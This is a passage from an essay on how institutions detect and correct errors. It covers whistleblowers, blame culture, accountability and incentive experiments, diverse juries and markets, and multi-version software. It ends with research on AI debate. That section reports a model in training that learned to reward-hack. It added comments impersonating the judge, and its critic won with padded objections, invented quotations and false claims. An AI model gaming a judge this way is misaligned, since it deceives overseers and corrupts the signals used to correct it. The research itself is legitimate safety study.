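The rewards for speaking up were mostly poor. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within the year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds came out in some other way, and they didn't win significantly more new clients. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried to profit from his information. He bet against the company's shares but stopped when he realised that this broke insider-trading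 rules. A professional short seller took his information without paying, a newspaper refused to buy it, and the government wouldn't hire him as a consultant.

The one large exception is the False Claims Act, which lets a person who reveals a fraud against the US government collect 15 to 30% of the money the government recovers. In three settled cases in the sample, the whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. The government pays for much of American healthcare, so employees in that industry are more likely to qualify. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in all other industries. Dyck and colleagues found that neither heavy regulation nor fewer layers of management explained the difference. The prospect of a reward also did not seem to bring many baseless accusations, since the share of frivolous lawsuits was lower in healthcare than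 elsewhere.

Nobody assigned these rewards at random, and employees exposed only 27 of the frauds, so the comparison is much weaker than the one in Gujarat. The figures are also shares of exposed frauds, so they can't show how many more frauds were exposed because of the money, or how many stayed hidden.

Changes in the law after the Enron and WorldCom scandals support the same conclusion. New rules made auditors more responsible for detecting fraud and took away management's power to hire and fire them. The share of exposed frauds that auditors uncovered rose from 6% to 24%. The same reforms protected employees from being fired for speaking up, but the share that employees uncovered fell from 18% to 13%. Much else changed in those years, including the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen. Still, protecting an employee's current job does little about hostile colleagues or a ruined career,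 and it doesn't help if the company goes bankrupt.

Auditors and whistleblowers report other people's wrongdoing, but when people have to report their own mistakes, stronger penalties can do harm. Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in eight hospital units and expected the better-run teams to have fewer. She reported in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) that the better-run teams had higher rates of detected errors. A second researcher, who didn't know the error rates, then observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff talked about mistakes. The more open units had more detected errors. In the less open units, nurses described being made to feel like children on trial, and kept mistakes to themselves if they could.

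Eight units is a small sample, and Edmondson couldn't count undetected errors. The open units might really have made more mistakes. Danish air traffic control provides a test in which the rules changed and the staff stayed. Controllers used to report very few incidents, because a report could lead to punishment and bad publicity. In 2001 Denmark made reporting compulsory but confidential, and promised not to punish controllers for what they reported. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture*, a 2004 report from the aviation industry's Global Aviation Information Network, the number of reports rose from about 15 a year to 980 in the first year. Many of these probably concerned trivial matters that nobody had bothered to report before. A better measure is the number of reported cases in which two aircraft came closer than the rules allow, which rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50. Controllers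 are unlikely to have become three times as careless in a year, so most such cases had probably gone unreported.

American pilots have had a similar arrangement since 1976. The aviation regulator first tried to collect reports itself, but pilots didn't trust the body that could take away their licences. NASA now receives the reports and removes the names. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a fine or suspension.

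Blame can leave more mistakes uncorrected even if it makes people more careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff make 100 mistakes a year and report half of them, so 50 go uncorrected. A harsh new manager frightens them into making only 80 mistakes, but they now report only one in ten, so 72 go uncorrected. The manager hears of 8 mistakes instead of 50 and may think the policy has worked.

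This evidence refutes the idea that more accountability is always better. People often cite it against the incentive position too, but fear of blame is itself an incentive, and the Danish controllers changed their behaviour when the penalty was removed, reporting what they had already seen. The person who knows most about an error is often the one who would suffer if it came out, so an organisation may have to give up some of its power to punish to get information.

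### When people could look harder

Silence is fairly easy to study because somebody already has the information. Testing whether incentives make people search for information is harder, and much of the evidence comes from laboratories.

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested whether partisan lawyers investigate more thoroughly than neutral ones. Law students played lawyers who gathered facts about a case at a cost and decided which to pass on to a judge. Some represented a party, and others worked for the court. The experimenters controlled how many of the facts favoured each side. When the early facts went against their client, the partisan lawyers searched harder than the court's lawyers. When the facts were balanced or favourable, the two groups differed little.

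The result partly supports the advocacy model, in which rewards for opposite outcomes make both sides search. Here the extra effort came from the losing side, and it made the evidence less representative, giving the judge a more balanced picture than the facts justified. Suppose a complete file holds twelve facts against the defendant and four in the defendant's favour. The defendant's lawyer finds all four, while the other side stops after eight because it is comfortably ahead. The judge then sees one favourable fact for every two unfavourable ones, when the true ratio is one to three.

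In an earlier experiment, published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1972, the same researchers found that adversarial presentation had an advantage for the person judging the case. They first gave some participants a series of cases in which the accused was plainly guilty, so that they would expect guilt in the next one, which concerned a fight in a bar. Participants who heard the evidence about the fight from two opposing presenters were less influenced by this expectation than those who heard the same facts from a single neutral presenter. Diamond and Zeisel, reviewing the book in which Thibaut and Walker collected their experiments, called the work a bold attempt to find out which system serves justice better. But the bar-fight experiment tested only part of each system, because its participants only listened, while judges in continental Europe question witnesses and can ask for more evidence.

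Later experiments suggest that the better procedure depends on which side knows the relevant facts. In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000), the economists Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues had participants argue over a case in which one side wanted to conceal a damaging fact. If only that side knew the fact, a judge who asked the questions was better at uncovering it. If the opponent also had some idea of it, adversarial procedure did better. This is what the theory of competing interested parties predicts.

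Accountability has a mixed record as well. In a 1983 experiment, the psychologist Philip Tetlock gave people evidence from a murder case, with the incriminating evidence first for some and last for others. People usually give too much weight to what they read first. Participants avoided this mistake if they learned before reading that they would have to justify their verdict. If they learned only afterward, they made it as much as people who never had to justify anything, because they had already taken in the evidence carelessly.

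Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that only very particular kinds of accountability make people think more carefully and self-critically. People have to know before they form an opinion that they will answer for it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy. It should also care more about how people reached their judgement than about how things turned out.

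If one of these conditions is missing, people find easier ways to cope. When they know what the audience thinks, they tend to move towards its view without much thought. When they have already committed themselves, they use the extra effort to defend what they said. An ordinary company auditor is exposed to both problems, since the client's wishes are obvious and the auditor's firm may have approved the same accounts the year before. The Gujarat reform gave auditors a better audience, because the engineering colleges had no preferred result and knew how to take the measurements.

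Accountability can even make judgements worse. In work by Tetlock and Richard Boettger, people predicted students' grades from how many hours they studied. Adding irrelevant details about the students made the predictions less extreme than they should have been. The effect was stronger among people who expected to justify their predictions, apparently because they conscientiously tried to use all the information they were given. Lerner and Tetlock conclude that accountability helps when errors come from inattention and people could correct them by thinking harder, but not when people don't know the rule they need.

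Published science has many errors of the first kind. Researchers in a large Institute for Replication project re-examined 110 recent papers with available data and code from leading economics and political science journals. They could reproduce the results of more than 85% of the papers, but found coding errors in about a quarter. Any competent person who opens the files can see such errors. The institute rewards this work mainly with credit, by offering participants the chance to become co-authors of the combined study.

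Other programmes pay cash. In 2020 the psychologist Nicholas Coles and colleagues gave five critics $200 each to examine a manuscript of their own that they had thought nearly ready to submit, and promised a further $100, up to a limit, for every critical problem. The critics reported about a hundred problems, and a neutral arbiter judged fewer than twenty of them to be critical.

A larger programme called ERROR began at the University of Bern in 2024, with 250,000 Swiss francs to examine about 100 influential papers over four years. Checkers receive up to 1,000 francs per paper and a bonus of up to 2,500 that depends on how serious the errors are. Authors receive a smaller payment for cooperating and another if the checker finds nothing serious. Paying authors to cooperate makes sense because checkers often need their files, as Herndon needed the spreadsheet behind *Growth in a Time of Debt*.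 But authors can refuse, and those who suspect a mistake have the most reason to do so. The first completed check, of a neuroscience paper by Jan Wessel, found only minor errors.

These results show that many errors remain in published work because few people look for them, which supports the incentive position. They don't show how much difference the payment made, because none of the programmes compared paid checkers with equally able unpaid ones, and people who volunteer for such work may enjoy finding mistakes. Paying people to find errors also gives them a reason to exaggerate those errors, so each programme needs somebody to decide which complaints are serious.

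### Errors that high stakes leave in place

A defender of incentives may say that most apparent blindness is lack of effort. If so, a large enough reward should remove it. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi, where they could afford to offer very large rewards. Some students could earn a bonus of $1.30 for a correct answer, a normal amount for such experiments, and others could earn $130, more than a typical participant's monthly income.

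The problems all have well-known traps. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5. In another, people must estimate how likely a woman who tests positive for breast cancer is to have it. Of every 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive, but so do 95 of the 990 healthy women. Only 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, or about 8%. Most people give a far higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is.

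In a third problem, people see four cards, marked 3, 8, green and brown, and have to test the rule that every card with an even number is green on the other side. They need to turn over the 8 and the brown card. Many turn over the green card, which can't break the rule whatever is on its back. People find the same problem easier when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol in a bar must be at least 18.

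| Problem | Correct with a $1.30 bonus | Correct with a $130 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a tempting wrong answer, like the bat and ball | 38% | 48% |
| Rare conditions, described in percentages | 11% | 8% |
| Rare conditions, described in numbers of people | 25% | 33% |
| Card problem, abstract version | 19% | 14% |
| Card problem, version set in a bar | 59% | 62% |

The larger bonus made students spend about 40% more time on each problem, so they were trying. But only the improvement in the first row was statistically significant. In a sixth task, students estimated quantities after seeing an irrelevant number, and their estimates moved towards that number just as much with a month's income at stake. When Enke and colleagues asked 68 researchers and students with training in experimental economics to predict the results, most expected the money to help more than it did.

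The bat-and-ball question differs from the others because a student who checks that 10 and 110 make 120 will notice the mistake and already knows enough to fix it. Someone who has never learned how to combine a test result with the rarity of a disease can spend another five minutes on the problem without getting any closer. Lerner and Tetlock made the same distinction for accountability.

The evidence is strongest for the abstract problems, where the experiment rules out an improvement of more than about 4 percentage points. For the two easier versions, it can't rule out gains of 14 and 18 points. The students also worked alone, in a session of about an hour, with no chance to take a course or consult a statistician. Someone with a month's income at stake and a week to prepare might well have done either. The experiment shows that money doesn't get people to produce an unfamiliar method on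 the spot, but it is weaker evidence about institutions, where people have time to look for help.

These errors were also not shared blind spots in the strict sense, because a few students always got the answer. If 11% of people solve a problem, the chance that at least one of ten people working separately will solve it is about 69%. The group still has to recognise the right answer. But it can correct the error because its members differ, and larger bonuses would not have changed those differences.

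In the American housing bubble, the stakes were much higher and people had years to think. House prices in twenty large metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Banks had turned mortgages into securities and sold them to investors. After the crash, an official inquiry reported that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions", and many people believed that the bankers had seen the error but kept quiet because their bonuses depended on selling more securities.

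In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) studied how managers who traded or issued mortgage securities bought and sold their own homes. Whatever their jobs rewarded, the managers had strong reason to be right about these decisions. The researchers picked them from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in 2006 and traced their property dealings through public records. They compared the managers with lawyers outside real estate and financial analysts who covered other industries, since neither group had special knowledge of housing.

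Between 2004 and 2006, the managers bought second homes and moved to more expensive houses more often than the comparison groups did. If they had known that a crash was coming, they would have sold property or at least avoided buying more. Their property investments also performed significantly worse than the comparison groups', and the difference was larger in Southern California, where prices rose and fell more sharply than around New York. Big bonuses might have led the managers to buy despite their doubts, but the analysts worked for similar firms and probably had good years too. The managers' purchases also don't seem to have been cautious given their incomes.

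The managers may have protected themselves in ways that the study's property records don't show, such as betting against building companies' shares. They weren't subprime borrowers, so their own purchases are weak evidence of what they thought of the riskiest loans. Cheng and colleagues also accept that someone who used all the available information sensibly might still have missed the bubble. Even so, the evidence counts heavily against the idea that most of these managers saw the crash coming and said nothing. They had expert knowledge and a great deal of their own money at risk, and still made the same mistake as most other people.

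Incentives may have helped to create that blind spot. Believing that house prices will keep rising is comfortable when one's salary depends on it, and managers who worked on the selling side, or at firms whose shares later did badly, fared particularly poorly with their own homes. If incentives did contribute, better pay schemes could have prevented some of the overconfidence, although a personal stake in being right wasn't enough to correct it once it had formed. A few investors who doubted that prices would hold bet against mortgage securities before the crash and made fortunes.

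## What happens when the people change and the incentives do not

The students in Nairobi and the mortgage managers on Wall Street kept making errors that cost them a lot of money. If cognitive diversity corrects such errors, changing who is in a group should help even when the rules and rewards stay the same. Researchers have tested this with juries, markets and encyclopedia editors. Most varied race, ethnicity or politics, which are easier to observe than how someone reasons, so an improvement in a mixed group doesn't by itself show that cognitive diversity caused it.

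### Juries that differ by chance

Courts regularly call new pools of potential jurors, chosen largely at random. Shamena Anwar, Patrick Bayer and Randi Hjalmarsson used this variation in *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (2012), a study of more than 700 felony trials in two Florida counties between 2000 and 2010. The adversarial procedure was the same throughout, and jurors gained nothing from either verdict. About 40% of the pools had no Black members, and most of the others had only one or two.

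| Jury pool | Black defendants convicted | White defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|
| No Black members | 81% | 66% |
| At least one Black member | 71% | 73% |

Because chance decided the jury pool, the cases in the two rows should be similar on average. Taken at face value, the figures mean that for at least one Black defendant in ten, the verdict depended on who had been called to court that day. For each of those defendants, one pool's verdict must be wrong, but nobody can tell which because nobody knows who was truly guilty. Every trial had opposing lawyers, and that didn't remove the difference between the pools.

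The study can't show how having a Black member in the jury pool changed the outcome. Florida seats six jurors in most felony trials, so many of the final juries must still have been all white. Black jurors may have weighed the evidence differently when they served, the lawyers may have chosen different white jurors, or white jurors may have behaved differently in a racially mixed group.

Sommers (2006), in *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, tested the last possibility with 29 mock juries in Michigan. Most of the participants were on real jury duty. Fourteen juries were all white, and fifteen had four white members and two Black members. The members of each jury sat together to watch a half-hour summary of the trial of a Black man accused of sexual assault. They voted in private, then deliberated for up to an hour.

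| | Mixed juries | All-white juries |
|---|---|---|
| White jurors who voted guilty before the discussion | 33.8% | 50.5% |
| Average length of discussion | 51 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Case facts discussed, out of 46 | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| False statements about the case | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| False statements that nobody corrected | 1.4 | 2.4 |

White jurors accounted for much of the improvement. In mixed juries they each raised an average of 5.3 new facts and made 0.7 false statements, compared with 4.3 and 1.2 in all-white juries. Their private votes also differed before anyone had spoken, so information from Black jurors can't explain that difference. Sommers suggests that white jurors in mixed groups wanted to avoid prejudice, and perhaps felt more accountable because they would have to justify themselves to Black colleagues. He measured neither motive, but if he is right, changing the people also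 changed the incentives, even though the official rules stayed the same.

The last two rows of the table matter most for error correction. Both kinds of jury corrected about two thirds of their false statements. The mixed juries were left with fewer errors because their members made fewer.

The mixed juries do seem to have questioned the assumption that racism was irrelevant, which the all-white juries protected. In all five all-white juries that mentioned racism, at least one member objected that it was irrelevant. This happened in only two of the nine mixed juries that mentioned it. Longino worried about shared assumptions of this kind, although a juror who objects to a topic may be avoiding discomfort rather than failing to see the point.

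Sommers couldn't compare verdicts because only one of the 29 juries convicted; 16 acquitted and 12 reached no agreement. A later mock-jury study found that deliberating with a more diverse group changed individual jurors' minds, but that the group's decision was harder to shift. The researchers describe the study in *Is diversifying groups enough for minority views to shape decisions?* on the Journal of Politics blog.

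### Markets that trusted too much

Neither jury study can show which groups were right. Levine, Apfelbaum and colleagues (2014), in *Ethnic diversity deflates price bubbles*, avoided this problem by running experimental markets in which they knew the true value of the shares. They put 180 people in Southeast Asia and North America into 30 markets of six traders each. In 16 markets, all the traders belonged to the largest local ethnic group. In the other 14, at least one trader came from an ethnic minority.

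The traders saw each other in a waiting room and then went to separate cubicles. They could see every bid and offer on a screen, but not who had made it. Everyone had enough information to calculate a share's value. In the standard version of these markets, a share pays a dividend each round, so if the average dividend is 10, a share is worth 40 with four rounds to go. The traders received their earnings in cash.

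Prices matched true values 58% better in the mixed markets. Before trading, each person had answered pricing questions alone, and people in the two kinds of market had done equally well. Once they traded, prices were more accurate than these answers in the mixed markets but often less accurate in the uniform ones. Traders in uniform markets were more willing to accept offers, especially those far above the true value, and their markets crashed more severely.

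The result is hard to explain by incentives alone. In every market, anyone who noticed an overpriced share could profit by selling it, yet the uniform markets left the errors in place or made them worse. The result also doesn't support the usual argument for cognitive diversity. Traders in mixed markets had no extra information and no better skills at the start, and both minority and majority traders priced more accurately. Levine and colleagues conclude that people surrounded by their own ethnic group trusted the other traders' decisions too much, and that a mixed market made everyone more careful.

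In *Ethnic diversity and price bubbles*, the finance professor Jayanth Varma objects that the experiment's uniform markets all consisted of the local majority. The bubbles might therefore have come from something about majority groups rather than from uniformity, and only markets made up entirely of one minority could separate the two explanations. Levine and colleagues also inferred the traders' caution from the offers they accepted. Their evidence that errors were more alike in uniform markets narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

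Still, the explanation fits what Sommers found, and *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity* (Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways it might work. People in a visibly mixed group may expect differing opinions, so they prepare more thoroughly and pay more attention to objections. People in a uniform group may assume that those who resemble them are probably right, and feel they ought to agree. If a colleague makes a claim that contradicts a document only you have, you will notice the conflict if you read the document carefully, but you may skim it if you expect everyone to agree.

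In the earlier formula, this kind of care raises d, the chance that a checker finds and reports a visible error. It needn't reduce the shared blind spot, s, because paying more attention doesn't give anyone a new method. This idea is close to the disagreement position, except that people only have to expect that they might disagree.

A benefit that rests on expectation may not last, because members of a mixed group who discover that they all think alike have less reason to stay alert. Steel and colleagues also point out that some of the benefit may depend on unjust attitudes, such as stereotypes or a habit of discounting what outsiders say. Someone who distrusts a minority colleague may check that colleague's claims more closely, but may also reject correct ones.

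### Editors from opposite camps

Political differences come closer to differences in belief. *The wisdom of polarized crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2019) studied Wikipedia, where volunteers with very different politics edit the same articles under the same rules. The researchers classified editors by how much each contributed to conservative and to liberal articles, and a survey confirmed that this reflected the editors' politics outside Wikipedia. According to Nautilus' *Wikipedia and the Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, the study covered 205,000 topics and judged quality by Wikipedia's own assessments, which are based on how readable, comprehensive and well sourced an article is.

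Articles by a balanced mix of strongly left-leaning and right-leaning editors were better than those by editors who mostly agreed. The pattern was clearest for political articles, but it also held for articles on social issues and even science. The mixed teams argued more competitively on the pages where editors discuss changes, and their debates were longer, more constructive and more focused on substance.

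Nobody paid these editors to argue, so the study suggests that opposing beliefs can motivate careful work without any reward. But Shi and colleagues didn't assign editors to articles. An important subject may attract both camps as well as more readers, better sources and more work. Wikipedia's assessments also measure an article's overall quality, and a comprehensive, well-sourced article can still contain a serious mistake. The study also doesn't show that the two camps reasoned differently. A conservative and a liberal may check a source in the same way and differ only in which sources they want to check.

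The effect probably depends on the rules too. Mixed teams appealed to Wikipedia's policies more often. James Evans, one of the researchers, said in the University of Chicago's *Politically polarized teams produce better work, analysis of Wikipedia finds* that a community without such rules could become toxic, with shorter conversations and lower quality. Because every article had the same rules, the study can't show how much worse the mixed teams would have done without them.

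### Small averages and rare disasters

Mixed groups do not, on average, perform noticeably better in ordinary work, even if they check more carefully. *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 research reports. Demographic diversity, job-related differences such as education, and cognitive diversity each had a positive average correlation with performance, but all three correlations were below 0.1. Even at 0.1, a team with above-average diversity would have only about a 53% chance of performing above average.

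The correlations were somewhat more positive for complex or creative tasks, as one would expect from Hong and Page's model. How long a team had worked together made little difference. This is weak evidence against the idea that the benefits of difference fade over time, though the effect was too close to zero to shrink much. Harrington notes in *Team diversity and performance* that managers' ratings gave different results from objective measures such as sales. A manager with a low opinion of some group may rate its members' work too harshly, so the objective measures are more reliable.

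The meta-analysis is strong evidence against promising companies that a more varied staff will improve their results. It is much weaker evidence about error correction, because most measures of performance cover ordinary output over a limited period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like-minded team lets through a disastrous error once every twenty years on average, and a mixed team once every fifty. In any one year, 95% of the like-minded teams and 98% of the mixed ones avoid disaster. Mixed teams have 60% fewer disasters, but if half the teams are mixed, the correlation between being mixed and avoiding disaster that year is only 0.08.

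A correlation that small could equally hide a large increase in rare disasters. To find out, researchers have to count the rare errors directly, which requires either a very long time or a task they can repeat very often.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software makes such repetition possible. Eckhardt and Lee's theory concerned N-version programming, in which separately written programs vote on the output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in 1986, reports the best-known test of whether such programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two universities the same task and told them not to discuss it with each other.

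Each student wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that examined radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any reference books. To be accepted, a program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

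Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the failures had been independent, two programs that each fail once in 1,000 cases would fail together once in a million. By the same reasoning, given the failure rates of all 27, at least two programs should have failed together in about 127 cases. They did so in 1,255, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once.

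Attending the same university didn't explain the overlap in the students' failures. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times, and they failed together 325 times, when chance would predict about two.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is mathematically valid for the angles concerned, but a computer stores only a limited number of digits. The cosines of 0° and 1° differ by just 0.00015, so a program may treat two different angles as equal. Other students tested whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. That angle is 180° if the point lies between the other two and 0° if it lies at one end, and more than one student forgot one of these cases.

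More pressure to be careful might not have helped these students, because Knight and Leveson attribute the first fault to a poor understanding of numerical analysis and the second to a poor understanding of geometry. The programmer with the most experience of this kind of system also made several of the same mistakes as others. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the task were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

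As Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts, programmers with different backgrounds made mistakes in the same places because those parts of the problem were hard. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later studied the same programs in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. They found that some programmers had made equivalent logical errors. Others had made apparently different errors that still caused failures on the same inputs, because certain special cases were hard to handle in several parts of the program.

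Knight and Leveson suggest another possible reason why about half of the faults they found involved two or more programs. Compilers and routine tests may be best at catching slips that only one person makes, so the faults that survive are disproportionately shared. If so, as an institution improves its ordinary checks, a growing proportion of its remaining errors will be ones that its members have in common.

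The experiment's published counts don't support the common claim that it proves diversity fails. We can use them to calculate how often a vote among three programs would go wrong, averaged over all trios and assuming that two wrong programs always outvote a right one.

| Arrangement | Wrong answers per million cases |
|---|---|
| One program | 702 |
| Three copies of one program | 702 |
| Three different programs, actual failures | 37 |
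| Three different programs, if failures were independent | 1 |

Three different programs together made about 34 times as many errors as an engineer would expect if their failures were independent. Someone who assumed independence when certifying a nuclear reactor would therefore badly underestimate the error rate. But the three programs still made 95% fewer errors than one program alone, while three copies of the same program would have made no fewer, so different programs are still a better choice than copies.

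No more than eight of the 27 programs failed on any one case, so the experiment revealed no blind spot shared by all of them. A small team drawn from the group could still have one if all its members had made the cosine mistake. The experiment could not have detected a mistake made by all 27 students and by whoever wrote the reference program, because their answers would have matched and been counted as correct. Knight and Leveson mention this possibility and consider it very unlikely.

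The experiment covered one problem, and the programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson warned against assuming that the result holds for other software. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. A defender of diversity could also say that the students were too similar. Of the 26 who described their backgrounds, 14 were still working towards a first degree. The other 12 had degrees in subjects from astronomy to management, but everyone had taken computer science courses, and all the programs were in the same language.

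Knight and Leveson drew a lesson for software from hardware engineers, who look for ways that several parts could fail together and change the designs to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to produce designs with different weaknesses. An institution could likewise identify the assumption that all its checkers share and look for someone who rejects it, instead of recruiting varied people and hoping that one of them does.

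### Varying beliefs and rewards together

None of these studies changed both what people believed and what they stood to gain. An experiment that did so could ask teams of checkers to examine a report containing planted errors. Each person would first read one of two randomly assigned briefings, one making the report's conclusion seem likely and the other making it seem unlikely. On some teams, everyone would have read the same briefing, and other teams would be mixed. Half the teams of each kind would earn a flat fee. The other half would earn a large bonus for every real error they reported and lose money for every false alarm.

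The invented figures below are the shares of planted errors that a defender of each position might expect the teams to find.

| Position | Like-minded, flat fee | Mixed, flat fee | Like-minded, bonus | Mixed, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 30% | 55% | 35% | 60% |
| Incentives | 30% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Disagreement | 30% | 55% | 55% | 60% |

Defenders of diversity and defenders of disagreement expect the same results under a flat fee, so an experiment that changes only the people can't decide between them. Their predictions differ only for like-minded teams with a bonus. Defenders of diversity expect these teams to keep searching the same places, while defenders of disagreement expect the money to substitute for an opponent. An experiment that changes only the rewards of like-minded teams can't decide between disagreement and incentives, because defenders of both expect a large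 improvement.

The design should also include teams made up entirely of doubters. A mixed team contains more people who doubt the report than a team of believers does, and doubt alone could produce an effect that seems to come from disagreement. Some mixed teams should not know that their members had read different briefings. If mixing helped only the teams that knew, the benefit would come from expecting disagreement, as Levine and colleagues' explanation implies. Some of the planted errors should be visible only to people who had learned a particular method, which the researchers would teach to only some participants. Including these errors would test whether a bonus can help untrained people find errors they would otherwise miss, or only makes them search harder for the kinds they can already recognize.

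Such an experiment would have to be large. Its main question is whether mixing helps less when the bonus is available. Answering that means comparing two differences, which takes about four times as many teams as measuring the effect of mixing alone with the same precision. Levine and colleagues used 30 markets, so matching their precision would take about 120 teams, before adding the teams of doubters, the concealed briefings and the special methods.

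## Copies of one AI model checking each other, compared with mixed models

An experiment that needs more than a hundred teams is expensive with people but routine with AI models. Researchers can also build a team from copies with identical weights to study checkers who think alike more directly than any human study allows. The results are easy to misread, though, because researchers use "debate" for two different arrangements.

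In one arrangement, two AI agents argue before a judge, and training rewards each agent for winning. In the other, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers, revise their own and vote. Agents in a voting team gain nothing by finding an error, so only the first arrangement tests whether adversarial incentives help correct errors. Voting teams show what agents gain from reading each other's work, and whether they gain more when they differ.

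### Opposed rewards before a weaker judge

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using debate to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which one is right. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the proposal assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. The proposal doesn't require the two systems to think differently, so copies of one model can argue both sides.

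Debate is meant to prevent reward hacking, a problem that arises in training. Developers often use a judge model to score a new model's answers, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the judge makes systematic mistakes, the new model learns to exploit them, and its scores rise while its answers get worse. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic with the same weights as the model it criticized could prevent this.

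The solver receives a competition-style maths problem, reasons in private and writes a solution. The critic reads the solution and writes a short objection. The judge, a smaller model that is not updated during training, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives the rest, so six votes for the solver give it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The solver and critic share one set of weights, and about half of each training batch trains the solving while the rest trains the criticism. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers only to measure the results, not to set the rewards.

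The judge could solve about 66% of the problems by itself. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

| What the training rewarded | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdict, with no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge's verdict after reading the critic | 74.7% |
| Matching the true answer | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the true answers. That gain is small, at two points, and Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to the critic's effect after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less and the solver's accuracy fell, whereas with one, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy held up. This matters because a developer who lacks the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so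 can't stop training in time.

Without a critic, the solver learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the solver still took shortcuts but didn't develop these tricks. The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, but also to quibble about the wording of the problem.

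Two results suggest that the opposed rewards mattered, though a second reader might have helped even without them. In early trials, critics that didn't learn alongside the solver brought no improvement. Kenton and colleagues also told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to make the strongest case against every solution. Both kinds became equally adversarial, because both were rewarded for attacking. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did.

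Devil's advocates may be weak because they don't believe what they argue or because they aren't rewarded for winning, and this result bears on which explanation is right. The AI critic had the same weights as its opponent and started with no contrary opinion, but it persistently opposed the other copy once it was rewarded for winning. This doesn't show whether people would respond to a rewarded advocate as this judge did.

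### Critics that exploit the judge

The same reward can teach a critic to win without finding errors. When Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of objections, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured them. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error fully. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. Human advocacy has the same weakness when a judge accepts worthless arguments.

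Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic's arguments then included invented quotations from the solution and false claims that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply did not improve the normal judge's accuracy, but it raised the weakened judge's accuracy almost to the level the normal judge reached without a reply.

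In another test, the critic was trained separately using the true answers. It learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but made slow progress when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. So the critic could recognize many of the solver's errors despite the shared weights, but had more trouble getting the judge to accept them as errors.

Wells and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result from a similar design. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues think the starting point explains the difference. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the problems, and the judge was already good at marking them, which probably led the researchers to handicap the model by restricting its private reasoning. This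 explanation may be right, but it comes from the team with the better result, whose own critic also exploited the judge until they limited its words.

Neither result establishes that copies check each other as well as different models do. Kenton and colleagues compared having a critic with having none, and didn't train a critic from another model against the same solver. They also used problems with a single correct answer, where a judge has the best chance of telling a sound objection from a merely clever one.

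### When a critic helps a judge

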